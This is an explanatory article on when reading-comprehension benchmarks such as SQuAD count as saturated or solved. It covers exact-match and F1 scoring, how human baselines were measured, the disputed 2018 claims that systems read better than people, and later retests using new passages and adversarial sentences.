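# When is a reading-comprehension benchmark solved? Saturation and human baselines

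## How reading-comprehension benchmarks are scored and what saturation means

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a fixed set of passages and questions with a scoring rule. Researchers use it to compare how well computer systems answer questions about a text. The best-known is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2016.

A benchmark is saturated, roughly, when the best systems all score near the top of what the test allows and nobody can reliably tell them apart. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) charted 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision and found that a large fraction quickly trended towards saturation. People also loosely call such benchmarks "solved". MNIST, an old collection of handwritten digits, has that reputation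 because current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it (*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2025). That score doesn't show how well the same methods would recognize digits in other people's handwriting, and most disputes about reading benchmarks concern a similar gap between scores on a test and performance outside it.

### Passages, questions and answers

Here is an invented passage of the usual sort, though shorter than most:

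> The stone bridge at Harrow Mill opened in 1874. In April 1912 a sudden spring flood carried away two of its five arches, and the town put steel spans in their place. Carts paid a toll until 1931.

In SQuAD's format, a system must answer by copying a span, or stretch of text, from the passage. For the question "What destroyed part of the bridge?", a good answer would be "a sudden spring flood". Any span in the passage is a candidate, so random guesses matched the stored answers on only 1.3% of SQuAD's test questions.

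A multiple-choice version would offer four options, such as fire, flood, war and neglect. The score is the share of questions the system gets right, and guessing earns 25% on average.

Other benchmarks require a number or free text as the answer. The answer to "How many of the original arches survived the flood?" is three, which appears nowhere in the passage, so the system must subtract. "Why did the town need steel?" can be answered in dozens of acceptable ways, which makes it awkward to mark automatically. Rajpurkar and colleagues listed easy marking as one advantage of spans but acknowledged that span questions are more constrained than the interpretative questions in advanced school tests. The formats are easy to confuse, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) wrongly described SQuAD's human readers as answering multiple-choice questions.

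### Exact match and F1

Span benchmarks usually have two scores. The official SQuAD script first converts the system's response and the reference answer (the one marked correct in the dataset) to lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is then 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise.

F1 gives credit for partial overlap. Suppose that the reference answer is "a sudden spring flood" and the system returns "spring flood carried away". After the clean-up the reference has three words, the response has four, and they share two. Exact match is 0. For F1 the script works out precision (how much of the response is in the reference) and recall (how much of the reference is in the response), and takes their harmonic mean:

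precision = 2/4 = 0.50

recall = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 4/7 ≈ 0.57

Questions in the development and test sets usually have several reference answers, each from a different crowd worker (someone paid to do small tasks online). The script compares the response with each one and keeps the highest score. If a second worker had marked just "spring flood", the same response would get an F1 of 0.67, but still no exact match. The benchmark's headline figures are the average exact-match and F1 scores over all questions, multiplied by 100.

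F1 treats an answer as a bag of words, ignoring order and meaning, so it can score a wrong answer above a correct one. Against the single reference "a sudden spring flood", the response "flood" scores 0.50 and "sudden spring" scores 0.80, though only "flood" is correct. Such cases are presumably rare, but people often disagree over where an answer span should begin and end. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that when people's answers on SQuAD didn't match, the cause was mostly a non-essential phrase, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". That pair gets an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 0.67, even though neither person misread the passage. Even careful readers therefore couldn't realistically be expected to get a perfect score.

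### Hidden test sets and leaderboards

Rajpurkar and colleagues split SQuAD's articles at random, with 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. Developers fit a system to the training set and use the development set, whose answers are public, to choose between versions and settings. The organisers keep the test set hidden and use it to compute each system's official score.

*CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang, 2017) explains how a team uploads its program to a shared computing platform and shows that it runs on the development set. The organisers then swap in the hidden questions and run it again. Because they hold the programs, the organisers can also test them later on questions written after the teams submitted.

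An easier arrangement is to release the test questions and withhold only the answers. Stanford's *CS 224N Default Final Project* (2022) did this for a class, but most of its test questions came from SQuAD's public development set, so students could have looked up the answers. The instructors therefore added a few new questions with unpublished answers, on which anyone who cheated would do conspicuously worse.

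The scores go on a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems on one benchmark. According to Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), teams in machine-learning competitions can submit repeatedly, and the leaderboard ranks each team by its best result so far. That best result is partly luck. For example, ten systems that would each get 90% of all possible questions right will usually get different scores on a test of 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the scores will have a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, and the highest of the ten will on average be about 91.5%. The extra 1.5 points come entirely from selecting the highest score. When people keep choosing systems on the same test set, this inflation builds up, and researchers call it adaptive overfitting.

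Keeping the answers secret also protects a benchmark less than it used to, because models now train on huge scrapes of the web. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that evaluators neither know nor control what is in a model's training data. Even when the answers are hidden, a model may have trained on the passage or on questions very similar to the hidden ones.

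### The human baseline

Many leaderboards include a human baseline, which is the score of a particular group of people who answered under particular conditions. A system that matches or exceeds this score has reached human parity. The baseline depends on several choices about how to measure it.

Human baselines vary in who answers the questions and how many people take part. The readers may be crowd workers, students, specialists or the people who created the dataset, and there may be anywhere from one to thousands of them. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, say the choice between novices and experts depends on the intended comparison, and they would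 exclude members of the research team.

It is less obvious how to combine their answers, and the choice can change the score considerably. *FQuAD* (2020), a French counterpart to SQuAD, had three human answers to each question. It scored each answer in turn against the other two and averaged the three results. Another method is to score the majority answer from several people, so that individual slips cancel out. UT Austin's leaderboard for CREAK, a set of true-or-false claims, lists a human score of 99.0 for people's pooled answers and 96.3 for the same people on average. *NewsQA* (2016) used its own method to put human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7, whereas the SQuAD paper had reported 90.5.

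People taking the test may answer every question or, to save money, only a sample. They may have seconds per question or as long as they like. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, has separate entries for the time participants were allowed and the time they spent. Burnell and colleagues say that people and systems should get the same instructions, response format and access to tools.

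### Four grounds for calling a benchmark finished

Claims that a benchmark is solved make headlines when they rest on human parity, meaning that a system matches the human score. The 2021 AI Index report tracked how many months passed before the best F1 score on each version of SQuAD exceeded the human score. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (natural language understanding), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) write that once systems outscore humans, many researchers tend to credit them with superhuman ability and consider some tasks solved. Parity compares only total scores, though. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) distinguish "human-level" performance, which means matching people's accuracy, from "human-like" performance, which would include similar errors and similar doubts, so a system can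 be human-level without being human-like.

A benchmark can also stop being useful because it no longer distinguishes between the top systems. The top three entries on Stanford's SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard all date from 2021, and their exact-match scores are within a tenth of a point of each other, so their ranking is almost no help in choosing between them.

The remaining errors may be in the answer key. If 40 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, a flawless reader scores 96%, which is the ceiling, the highest score that the items and the scoring rule allow in practice. A system that scored 98% would have to reproduce at least 20 of the mistakes, either by luck or because it had learned the habits of whoever wrote the key. Wrong, ambiguous or incomplete reference answers are called label noise, and they lower the human score too. Ying and colleagues had 117 people answer samples from nine benchmarks,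 mostly of social and moral judgement. On average, participants agreed with the official label 69.7% of the time. On one task, telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, they agreed 45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Questions like these may not have a single right answer, so the study is weaker evidence about questions whose answers are stated in the passage.

The strictest standard for calling a benchmark solved is that success carries over to new data. Ott and colleagues note that systems with very high scores on language benchmarks often got them by exploiting quirks of the dataset, which didn't work on other data. To check for this, researchers write new questions, using either the same kind of source or a different one. *SQuAD*'s passages come from Wikipedia, and *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) includes a SQuAD-style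 test set from New York Times articles. (Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the data it is later used on.) According to the Max Planck essay, the ranking of models tends to stay the same on new data, but their absolute scores do not, even when the two datasets are similar. Human parity depends on absolute scores, so a model that matches people on one set of passages may score below them on another, even if the ranking of models doesn't change. Researchers have to test people on the new passages too, because the human score may fall by as much as the model's.

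Whether systems have passed the human baseline and whether a benchmark can still distinguish between them are separate questions. For example, two benchmarks might each have 1,000 questions and a human baseline of 88. On the first, the five best systems score from 89 to 97. All five have passed the baseline, but the benchmark still separates them, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2 points between first and fifth, and the actual gap is 8. On the second, the five best systems score between 60 and 61. Chance could easily produce a gap of 4 points there, so the systems are indistinguishable, even though all five are far below the human baseline.

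### Saturated, stagnated and solved

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) distinguish those two situations in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They define a benchmark as saturated when the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but may still be well short of the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, as the second imaginary benchmark has. The first is neither saturated nor stagnated, even though five systems have beaten the human baseline. Akhtar and colleagues leave human baselines out of their definition partly because of cases like this.

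The distinction matters because scores on a stagnated benchmark can start rising again. A flat record may mean that methods have stalled or that researchers have lost interest. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 curves of best results over time by shape, and 241 most resembled a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump. Anyone who had retired those benchmarks during the flat stretch would have missed the jump. Telling a stagnated benchmark from a saturated one is hard because it requires knowing where the ceiling is. Akhtar and colleagues concede that reliable estimates of the ceiling seldom exist, and they use the best score so far as a stand-in.

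Calling a benchmark "solved" means claiming that systems have the ability it was built to test. Akhtar and colleagues allow that saturation can mean this, provided that the benchmark was a valid test of a clearly defined ability. The scores cannot establish that it was, because a system could reach the ceiling on a thousand questions like the one about the bridge either by reading or by learning that when a question opens with "What destroyed", the answer is usually the phrase just before the verb.

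## SQuAD 1.1 and the 2018 claim that machines read better than people

In January 2018 Microsoft and Alibaba each announced a system that had outscored people on SQuAD, and within days several news outlets reported that computers could now read better than humans. On exact match, one of SQuAD's two measures, Microsoft's system led the human baseline by about a third of a percentage point and Alibaba's by less. People still scored higher on F1, the other measure. The significance of these results depends largely on how the human score was obtained.

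### How crowd workers wrote the questions

Rajpurkar and colleagues began with the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles ranked highest by PageRank, a measure of importance based on the links between pages. They chose 536 of these at random and removed images, tables and paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs.

They then hired crowd workers in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, accepting only people with at least 1,000 earlier tasks and an approval rate of 97%. Workers earned $9 an hour and had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the answers in the text. The instructions encouraged workers to write hard questions and avoid the paragraph's wording, and the website disabled copying and pasting. The workers produced 107,785 questions with answers.

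People disagreed about how hard these questions were. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 of them by hand, and every one differed in wording or grammar from the sentence that held its answer. About 14% required the reader to combine sentences. *NewsQA*, which introduced a similar dataset built from CNN articles, labelled 1,000 SQuAD questions and put 39.8% in its easiest category, where the question's important words appear beside the answer and a keyword search would do well. Both findings can be true, because a sentence can share a question's key words and still have different grammar. *NewsQA* was offering a harder alternative to SQuAD, which could have biased the labelling, but it put 32.7% of its own questions in the same category.

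### One worker's answer against the others

To get more than one answer to each question in the development and test sets, Rajpurkar and colleagues showed the paragraphs and questions to other workers and asked for the shortest span that answered each question. The recommended pace was five questions in two minutes, and the pay was again $9 an hour, or 24 seconds and 6 cents per question. At least two of these workers answered each question, which made at least three answers including the question writer's own.

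The human score came from these same answers. For each question, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second answer as the human response and the others as references. The "human" on the leaderboard is a composite of many workers, each of whom answered the questions on one or more articles but not the whole test.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, gives an example of this method's effect in *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), its check of the news coverage. Asked about the home of the Scottish Parliament, two workers marked "Scottish Parliament building" and one marked "Edinburgh". Both answers are reasonable, but the second person's "Edinburgh" matched neither of the reference answers and lowered the human score. A system that answered "Edinburgh" would have got full marks, because its references included that worker's answer.

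The human scores also varied with the kind of answer. On the development set, the workers' F1 was 95.4 for people's names and 93.9 for dates, but 84.5 for clauses and 82.4 for verb phrases. This pattern would be expected if most mismatches were over where a span begins and ends, because that is usually obvious for a name and much less so for a clause.

SQuAD also has two official human scores. In their 2016 paper, Rajpurkar and colleagues reported 77.0 exact match and 86.8 F1 on the test set. Stanford's leaderboard lists 82.304 and 91.221, and cites the same paper. The paper's results are all for version 1.0 of the dataset and the leaderboard uses version 1.1, but neither includes an explanation of why the human exact-match score rose by 5.3 points.

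The rise is too large to be chance on a test with thousands of questions, but the reason for it is unclear. Adding more reference answers would have raised systems' scores as well as the human score, yet Rajpurkar and colleagues mention that an early neural system did about equally well on both versions. The revision may have removed blank answers, which workers could submit if they thought the paragraph didn't contain the answer. But only 2.6% of questions across the development and test sets had a blank from even one extra worker, which seems too few to account for the whole rise.

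### The scores in January 2018

According to the leaderboard, Microsoft's r-net+ scored 82.650 on exact match on 3 January and Alibaba's SLQA+ scored 82.440 on 5 January, against a human score of 82.304. Both entries were ensembles, which combine the answers of several models, while the human score came from one hurried worker per question. The single-model versions scored 79.901 and 80.436, and no single model on the leaderboard passed the human score until May.

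On F1, Microsoft's system scored 88.493 and Alibaba's 88.607, while the human score was 91.221. It may seem odd that people could be behind on one measure and well ahead on the other, but the reason is in the answers that didn't match. An exact match has an F1 of 1, so the average F1 of the remaining answers follows from the two totals:

people: (91.221 − 82.304) / (100 − 82.304) ≈ 0.50

Microsoft: (88.493 − 82.650) / (100 − 82.650) ≈ 0.34

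Alibaba's figure is 0.35. When a worker's answer failed to match, it overlapped with a reference more than a system's failed answer did. This suggests that the workers more often had the right phrase with a few words too many or too few, while the systems more often chose the wrong phrase.

The lead on exact match was also very small. The test set has 9,533 questions, according to *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), the paper on SQuAD's second version. Microsoft's system exactly matched a reference answer on 7,879 of them, Alibaba's on 7,859 and the workers on 7,846. So Microsoft was 33 questions ahead of people and Alibaba 13.

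One way to judge a lead of 33 questions is to ask how much a score would typically vary if Stanford drew a new test set of the same size from the same kind of material. For Microsoft's score the standard error is

√(0.8265 × 0.1735 / 9,533) ≈ 0.0039, or 0.39 points,

which is already larger than the 0.346-point lead.

This comparison isn't quite right, because the system and the workers answered the same questions. An unusually hard test set would lower both scores and might not change the gap between them. The uncertainty in the gap depends on how many questions exactly one side got right. If there were 1,000 of these, the standard error of the lead would be about √1,000, or 32 questions, nearly the same as the lead itself. For the lead to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, there would have to be fewer than about 280. Each side missed more than 1,600 questions, so they would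 have had to miss almost exactly the same ones. The leaderboard lists only totals, so the true number is unknown, but such close agreement is unlikely because their misses seem to have been quite different.

The date on which systems "passed people" also depends on which human score is used. The table compares the leaderboard's entries with five human scores for SQuAD.

| Human score | Source of the human score | First system above it |
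|---|---|---|
| F1 of 80.7 | *NewsQA* | January 2017 (IBM, 81.3) |
| Exact match of 77.0 | Rajpurkar and colleagues, version 1.0 | July 2017 (HIT and iFLYTEK, 77.8) |
| F1 of 86.8 | Rajpurkar and colleagues, version 1.0 | November 2017 (Allen Institute for AI, 87.4) |
| Exact match of 82.3 | Stanford's leaderboard, version 1.1 | January 2018 (Microsoft, 82.65) |
| F1 of 91.2 | Stanford's leaderboard, version 1.1 | September 2018 (Microsoft, 91.7) |

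The first three rows are only approximate, because the systems were tested on version 1.1 and the people may not have answered the same questions. Even so, the dates span 20 months. An earlier Microsoft entry in September 2018 scored 0.02 points below the human F1. In October, Google's BERT, a language model first trained on large amounts of ordinary text, reached 93.160.

### Two references for people, three for systems

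Rajpurkar and colleagues scored people against one fewer reference answer than systems. A system's response could match any of the three or more stored answers, but the second worker's answer, which served as the human response, could match only the others.

Suppose that 60% of careful readers mark span A and 40% mark span B, and that they choose independently. A person scored against two references fails only if both references are the other span. The chance of a match is therefore

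0.6 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.504 + 0.256 = 76.0%.

With three references it would be

0.6 × (1 − 0.4³) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6³) = 0.5616 + 0.3136 ≈ 87.5%.

Suppose a system always answers A and is scored against three references. It fails only if all three workers marked B, so it matches at least one reference 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% of the time.

The system scores 17.6 points more than the person on questions of this kind, although neither has misread anything. The extra reference accounts for 11.5 points. The other 6.1 come from always choosing the more popular span, which an individual reader has no way of knowing. A system can learn which spans are popular because it trains on 87,599 examples of where crowd workers begin and end their answers. Combining several models probably helps too, since the others can outvote one model's unusual choice.

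A small share of questions like this would be enough to produce Microsoft's lead. If 3% of the test questions split readers 60 to 40 and everyone agreed on the rest, the third reference alone would add 0.35 points. The real share is very likely higher, because the workers' answers failed to match on 17.7% of the test questions, and most such mismatches were over non-essential phrases. If Stanford had scored people and systems against the same number of references, people would probably still have been ahead in January 2018.

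A simple remedy would have been to leave out the second worker's answer when scoring the systems too. In the example above, the system's score would then fall to 84.0%, against the person's 76.0%. This would remove the system's unfair advantage of an extra reference answer, but the system would still benefit from knowing the popular answer. Pooling several people's answers would address this, because a majority of readers would also tend to choose A.

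Rajpurkar and colleagues, who created SQuAD, acknowledged in 2018 that their original method had evaluated a single human's performance and so probably underestimated human accuracy. Declerck and colleagues repeated this criticism in 2023. In July 2021 a system from LG AI Research reached 90.622 on exact match, so the human score of 82.304 was well below the highest score possible.

### What the companies and newspapers said

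Alibaba made a bolder claim than Microsoft. *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, an announcement on the company's news site, Alizila, quoted Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, calling the result "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". The announcement gave the exact-match scores but didn't mention F1. Microsoft spoke of human parity, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that computers were still a long way from reading general text as people do.

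Each company had some basis for saying it was first. The leaderboard dates Microsoft's entry two days before Alibaba's. But Alibaba said Microsoft's result became final a day after its own, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Fortune, *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). Alibaba dated its score to 11 January, so the leaderboard may record when teams submitted their systems rather than when the results came back.

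Luo Si also said that machines could now answer objective questions such as "what causes rain" with high accuracy. Rajpurkar and colleagues used a similar SQuAD question as an example in their paper: "What causes precipitation to fall?" The answer is "gravity", and the paragraph supplied with the question states that precipitation "falls under gravity". A system can answer this without knowing anything about rain if it can connect the question to the right few words in the supplied paragraph.

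Most of the coverage left out this detail. CNN reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading, and Newsweek reported that AI could read better than humans. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba's system had answered more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset, including the training questions. It also described the questions as a test of whether models can process large amounts of information, although each question comes with a single paragraph. Sceptical articles made mistakes too. The Next Web's *Reading robots aren't here to threaten your jobs* (2018) said the systems could search all of Wikipedia, which would have made the task considerably harder.

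### The replies from researchers

Many researchers objected that SQuAD tested only a small part of reading. Percy Liang, one of its creators, said even elementary-school comprehension tests are harder, because they often ask why a character did something or what would have happened otherwise. He explained that a system could respond to the word "when" in a question about somebody's birth by searching the passage for dates. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the test showed machines could highlight relevant passages, not that they understood them.

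Drew Harwell of the Washington Post collected further reactions in an article that the Valley News reprinted. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the systems brittle because small changes to a paragraph could make them fail badly. Researchers had already demonstrated this in 2017 by inserting misleading sentences. Stephen Merity, a language researcher at Salesforce, called the result an "amazing achievement" but said that calling it superhuman was "madness". He pointed out that the models couldn't signal when a paragraph didn't contain the answer. SQuAD didn't require this, because every question was supposed to have an answer in its paragraph.

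*AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines*, an Associated Press story (O'Brien, 2018), gives an example of a mistake by Microsoft's system. Asked which Carolina Panthers player made the most interceptions in the 2015 season, the system chose Josh Norman, although the paragraph credited him with four and Kurt Coleman with seven. This was a misreading rather than a disagreement about which words to include in the answer, which fits the evidence from the F1 scores. But one error is weak evidence about a system that was right on more than 82% of the test, and the workers made errors too.

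Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher at Bar-Ilan University, objected to treating the human score as a measure of how well people read. In a comment that Full Fact quoted, he said that SQuAD was a benchmark for machine-learning methods and that its creators had tested people "to assess the quality of the dataset, not the humans' abilities". On this view, the score of 82.304 measures how consistently workers marked the same span, and a low score would have suggested that the questions were vague or the answers unreliable.

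Goldberg was right about what the number measured. In their 2016 paper, Rajpurkar and colleagues described the human F1 as based on agreement between annotators. Measuring human ability would have required more time, better pay and some attempt to find good readers. But they had also presented the score as a target, so the companies didn't invent the comparison, though they exaggerated what passing the score meant. The paper's abstract cites the gap between their best model's F1 of 51.0 and the human 86.8 as a sign that SQuAD was a good challenge, and the leaderboard has "Human Performance" as its top row. Rajpurkar told Harwell that "the goal has always been to get to human-level performance".

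### The case for calling it a milestone

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told O'Brien that systems can't do better than people on a test like SQuAD, because people define what is correct. He was impressed that the systems had matched human performance. His claim is too strong if it refers to scores, since a system can outscore an individual without reading any better, as the example with spans A and B shows. But it points to the best argument for the milestone, which doesn't depend on the 33 questions.

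When Rajpurkar and colleagues published SQuAD in 2016, their best model got 40.4% of the test questions exactly right. The better of the first systems on the leaderboard that August, from Singapore Management University, scored 60.474%. Seventeen months later, Microsoft's system scored 82.650%. The systems had no list of options to choose from, and the hidden test questions came from articles outside the training set. A system that only looked for the nearest date or name would struggle to match Microsoft's score, since names, dates and other numbers make up only about half of SQuAD's answers.

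By early March 2018, Google and a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology (HIT) and the Chinese speech company iFLYTEK had also passed the human exact-match score. In October, BERT was ahead of people by 5.1 points on exact match and 1.9 on F1. A lead of 489 questions is too large to be chance, but the extra reference and the advantage of knowing the popular answer might explain much of it. If 29% of the questions split readers the way the A-and-B example does, those two effects would produce a 5.1-point lead.

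Rajpurkar argued at the time that before SQuAD nobody could have been confident that computers would ever answer factual questions about Wikipedia paragraphs as well as people. By 2018 they did about as well as a crowd worker with 24 seconds per question, provided the answer was in the paragraph. That is much less than reading in the ordinary sense, but it is useful for search and for finding facts in long documents. Microsoft was already using similar models in Bing.

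## SQuAD retested with new passages, misleading sentences and better-prepared readers

By 2020 one of the best systems on SQuAD, a language model called XLNet, had an F1 of 95.1, nearly four points above the official human score. That number was suspect for two reasons. Researchers had spent almost four years choosing systems by their scores on the same 9,533 hidden questions, which could have inflated the scores, and every question was about a paragraph from Wikipedia. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, by John Miller and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, investigated both problems by building four new versions of SQuAD's test set.

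### Four new test sets

Miller and colleagues got the original code from SQuAD's creators and used it to build four new question sets. One uses 48 new articles from the list of 10,000 Wikipedia articles that SQuAD drew on, in the versions online around June 2016, when SQuAD came out. The other three use New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched the passages to SQuAD's in length and hired crowd workers with the same qualifications, instructions and hourly pay (adjusted for inflation). Each set has between 7,938 and 10,065 questions.

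Researchers had already tried SQuAD systems on other datasets, but those datasets also differ in who wrote the questions and how. People score about 10 F1 points lower on NewsQA than on SQuAD, for example, so a system's lower score there is hard to interpret. The new sets differ from SQuAD almost only in the source of the text.

Stanford's platform had stored the submitted programs, so Miller and colleagues could run more than 100 of the leaderboard's systems unchanged.

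### Three reasons for a lower score

A system's score can fall on a new test set for three reasons, which Miller and colleagues separate with a simple identity. Let F(S) be its score on the original test set S, and F(D) the score it would get on all the questions that the same process could have produced. F(S′) and F(D′) are the same things for the new test set. Then

F(S) − F(S′) = [F(S) − F(D)] + [F(D) − F(D′)] + [F(D′) − F(S′)]

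(The paper uses losses instead of scores, which only reverses the signs.) The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the inflation that comes from choosing systems on the test set. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of the new kind of text. The third is the generalization gap, the chance variation from which new questions were sampled.

Suppose a system scores 90.0 on SQuAD but would score 89.0 on all possible questions of that kind. It would score 80.0 on all possible questions about Amazon reviews, and it scores 80.4 on the ones in the new test set. Its score therefore falls by 9.6 points, of which 1.0 comes from adaptivity, 9.0 from the change in distribution and −0.4 from luck.

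Nobody can observe F(D) or F(D′) directly, so the study relies on its design to separate the possible causes of a score drop. Chance has little effect with thousands of questions, and the 95% confidence intervals on the new Wikipedia set are about ±0.6 points. The new Wikipedia passages are also as similar as possible to the old ones, so the distribution gap should be near zero, and a large drop in scores on them would point to adaptive overfitting.

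### No sign of adaptive overfitting

Scores fell by an average of 1.5 points on new Wikipedia passages. The old and new scores lie close to a straight line, with each extra point on the old test set corresponding to 0.92 points on the new one. This is evidence against overfitting to the test set, which should have made later systems level off on the new questions while they kept improving on the old ones.

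The best systems lost more than the old ones. XLNet fell by 2.7 points, whereas BiDAF, a popular system from 2016, fell by 0.7. Slightly worse questions or reference answers in the new test are a more likely explanation than mild overfitting, because three people who took both tests also fell by 2.7 points, from 95.1 to 92.4, and nobody had selected them for their SQuAD scores. Such flaws would lower the scores of the most accurate readers the most.

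It's less surprising that the study found no overfitting when you estimate how large the effect could have been. If 100 systems would each get 90% of all possible questions exactly right, and their errors are independent, the best score among them on SQuAD's 9,533 test questions will be about 0.8 points too high on average. Real systems make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. Developers who use each result to design the next system could inflate scores by more than this, but the study would have had trouble detecting an inflation of half a point, and it wouldn't have mattered much.

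Even on the development set, whose answers are public, systems scored close to their results on the hidden test. The three exceptions were systems whose developers had trained them directly on the development set.

### Newspapers, Reddit posts and product reviews

The change of text mattered much more. On average, systems lost 3.8 F1 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The table gives F1 scores for some of these systems. Delphi's developers trained it on SQuAD and five other question-answering datasets, while the other systems learned question answering from SQuAD.

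| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| Delphi | 94.7 | 92.2 | 93.4 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| Three people | 95.1 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |

The averages include many old systems, and the better systems lost less. On Amazon reviews, BiDAF fell by 21.0 points and XLNet-123 by 9.2. Across all the systems, each extra point on SQuAD corresponded to about 1.4 extra points on Amazon reviews. So competition on SQuAD produced systems better at answering questions about other text, though a system that scored 95 on SQuAD could score lower elsewhere.

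The original XLNet, which had tied with the three people on SQuAD, lost 10.7 F1 points and nearly 40 exact-match points on the New York Times passages, while the closely related XLNet-123 lost only 2.2 F1 points. The much larger drop in exact match suggests that XLNet usually found the right place in the text but returned a slightly different string. Miller and colleagues tried standardising the punctuation, but this didn't fix the problem.

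They also looked for features of the new questions that would explain the falls, but the cause remained open. Differences in the kinds of answers accounted for only 2 to 3 of the 14 points lost on Reddit, and differences in sentence structure accounted for about 1.9. More of the Reddit questions required outside knowledge to connect the question's wording with the passage's (20.3% of a sample, against 8.3% for SQuAD), but adjusting for the kinds of reasoning required explained almost none of the fall. Bad questions did not explain the fall on Amazon either, since removing them by hand from part of that set changed the average score by 0.09 points.

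### Three practised readers

The three people in the table are the study's student and postdoc authors. Each first answered 500 SQuAD training questions and compared their answers with the reference answers, and so learned how much detail SQuAD's answers usually include. They then answered about 1,000 questions from each new set and from SQuAD's development set, on the same website the crowd workers used.

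The authors scored 95.1 on SQuAD, 3.9 points above the leaderboard's human score, which came from scoring one crowd worker's answer against the others. Practice and motivation probably account for much of the difference. The scoring was also fairer, because the script could compare the authors' answers with every reference, as it does for systems. BERT's October 2018 result was 1.9 points above the leaderboard's human score but 1.9 points below the authors' score.

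One objection is that these authors aren't typical readers. They knew the purpose of the study, had a stake in the result and had spent months on the dataset. Cowley and colleagues' guidelines would have excluded them. I think this is a strong objection to one use of their scores but a weak objection to another.

The score of 95.1 overstates how well people in general read. It is closer to an estimate of what a careful reader can get on SQuAD, and so of the highest achievable score. The choice of human baseline affects claims that models have matched people. If the leaderboard's crowd workers, who scored 91.2, also lost 3 points on Amazon reviews, they would score about 88, barely above Delphi's 87.7.

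The scores are better evidence that the new passages aren't much harder for people, because they compare the same three readers, the authors, across test sets. The authors had practised only on Wikipedia, which should have made their scores fall more on other text. The new Wikipedia set is the fairest starting point because it came from the same process as the other three sets. Compared with their scores on it, the authors lost only 0.2 points on Reddit and 0.3 on Amazon, while BERT-Large lost about 10 on each. The authors may have tried harder on the new sets, or less practised readers might struggle more with Reddit posts. An easy check would be to score the new crowd workers' answers against each other, as Rajpurkar and colleagues did in 2016.

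The gap on Reddit and Amazon also remains whichever of the three authors you choose. The lowest author score on Amazon was 91.2, and its 95% interval, 89.6 to 92.8, is still entirely above Delphi's score. On the New York Times, the lowest was 93.7, and its interval includes Delphi's 93.4.

### A misleading sentence

Three years earlier, Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) had changed SQuAD's passages deliberately. Its main method, AddSent, adds a sentence to the end of the passage that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program changes some key words, turning "ABC" into "NBC" and "domestic" into "foreign". It then picks a fake answer of roughly the right type, here "Central Park", and combines it with the altered question to make a statement: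 "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers correct the grammar, and other workers throw out any sentence that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer.

This leaves up to five versions of the sentence for each question. AddSent tests a system on all of them and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. A milder method, AddOneSent, picks one at random.

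On 1,000 development questions, the average F1 of 16 published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent and to 46.6 under AddOneSent. One system correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, but switched to Jeff Dean after the program added that Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

Jia and Liang also tested people, taking the majority answer of three crowd workers. Their F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent, mostly because AddSent keeps the worst of several results. If a group of readers gets 5% of questions wrong for unrelated reasons, then on about 23% of questions at least one of five groups will be wrong. Under AddOneSent, which avoids this problem, people lost only 3.4 points, against 28.8 for the systems. When the systems went wrong under AddSent, they took their answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of cases, compared with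 27.3% for people.

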